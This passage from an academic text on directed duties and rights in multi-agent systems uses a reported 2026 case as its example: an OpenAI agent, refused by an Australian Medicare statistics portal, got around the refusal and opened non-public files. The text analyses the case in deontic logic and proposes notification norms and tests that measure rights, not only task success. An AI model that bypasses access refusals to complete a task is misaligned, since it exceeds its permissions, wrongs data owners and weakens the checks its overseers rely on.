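### A right against everyone

The gatekeeper works for the university, and the agents in m have accepted its terms, but other rights bind people who have not agreed to any terms. In September 2026, the Australian government disclosed that an AI agent had infringed such a right.

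OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation (TechRadar, *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*). On 18 June, the agent requested information from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent got around the refusal. The government says the agent opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The portal holds aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI also said its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government was still investigating.

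On this account, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, has a claim against everyone that they not open its non-public files without permission, and the agent infringed that claim. The evidence so far does not suggest that the agent also infringed a patient's right to privacy.

Let s stand for Services Australia, let *opened* mean that somebody opens the non-public files, and let Allowed(s, y) mean that s has allowed y to open them. For every y:

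¬Allowed(s, y) → O_{y→s} ¬G_y *opened*

The agent would have had this duty even without the portal's refusal. If a fault had left the files open to any visitor, the agent could have opened them but still would not have had permission. The refusal matters as evidence, because after it the agent had no reason to treat the files as public.

The agent also visited three other government websites. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that officials described these visits as authorised access to public information, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had warned that these sites might have been affected too. If the officials are right, the agent was at liberty to read those pages. An agent that may use the web therefore needs to distinguish, often within the same task, pages it is at liberty to read from pages whose owners have a claim against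 its access.

The table compares how well several of the specifications can state the claim.

| Specification | Can it state the claim? |
|---|---|
| Sergot's normative positions | Partly. They can forbid everyone to open the files, but cannot show that the duty is owed to Services Australia. |
| Norman and colleagues' agreements | No. They bind only the parties, and no agreement gave rise to this duty. |
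| Singh's commitments | Only with an added rule that creates commitments for debtors who have promised nothing. |
| Lindahl's reduction | Yes, once somebody stipulates that opening the files wrongs Services Australia. |
| Markovich's directed duties | Yes, if Services Australia would have a claim that a court order a remedy. |
| Term-modal logic | Yes, in one formula that covers everyone. |
| AgentSpec | No. OpenAI could use it to make its agent stop after a refusal, but the rule would give Services Australia no claim. |

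The specifications built on agreements, which suited the sale best, are the worst fit for the intrusion. Markovich's account of criminal law could cover the intrusion too. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion before writing new ones about AI.

#### Whose breach was it?

The rule of representation that bound Ada to a's purchases gives the wrong answer here because it covers only authorised acts. OpenAI says it did not intend what its models did, so the rule would not attribute the act to OpenAI. Limiting the rule to authorised acts makes sense for contracts, where Ben can check a's mandate before he accepts an order. Services Australia could not check the agent's mandate in this way because it never agreed to deal with the agent.

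The tool model treats the act as OpenAI's own, so the problem does not arise. Alternatively, a separate rule for rights against everyone could make owners responsible for anything their agents do while working on a task for them, because the owner chose to send the agent out and the counterparty had no say. Neither approach determines who is liable under Australian law.

#### A breach that the creditor had not noticed

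OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and notified Services Australia on 10 September, according to TechRadar. The notification came 84 days after the breach and 30 days after the discovery. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

Until September, Services Australia had grounds for complaint that it did not know about. The case supports the view that a breach is a violation even before the creditor recognises it, since otherwise there would have been no violation all summer. It also shows a weakness in leaving the remedy to the creditor, who cannot use the power to recognise a breach until it learns of the breach.

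A contrary-to-duty norm can close this gap by requiring an owner who learns that its agent has infringed somebody's right to notify that party within a fixed time, such as three days. The time should run from the discovery, because an owner cannot report what it does not know. The norm would also need to define "notice". OpenAI sent its message to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report possible vulnerabilities, and Albanese complained about both this and the delay. The norm could count a message as notice only if it goes to an address that the agency monitors for incidents.

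### Following a policy and respecting a right

Testing whether an agent follows its instructions does not establish whether it respects other people's rights. The Medicare agent was trying to find answers, so a test that counted only correct answers would have rewarded it for opening the files.

A stricter test could give an agent a written policy and check whether the agent follows it while serving a customer. Suppose Ben's policy for his agent b is to refuse all refunds after 14 days, while the contract gives buyers 30 days. On day 20, Ada's agent asks for a refund and b refuses. Agent b passes the test, which measures whether b does what it owes Ben, but Ben has breached his duty to Ada.

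A test of rights would need a record of who owes what to whom. Some cases should include a conflict between the owner's instructions and a counterparty's claim. Others should have the counterparty waive its claim, so that an agent that still follows the original rule gets the answer wrong. The test should also include outsiders, such as Services Australia, who have claims but take no part in the conversation.

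The results should cover long series of transactions as well as single ones. An agent with a 95% chance of respecting every right in one sale has only about a 36% chance of completing twenty sales without a breach, if its failures are independent. An average score of 95% could also come from an agent that treats almost everyone correctly but wrongs the same counterparty every time.
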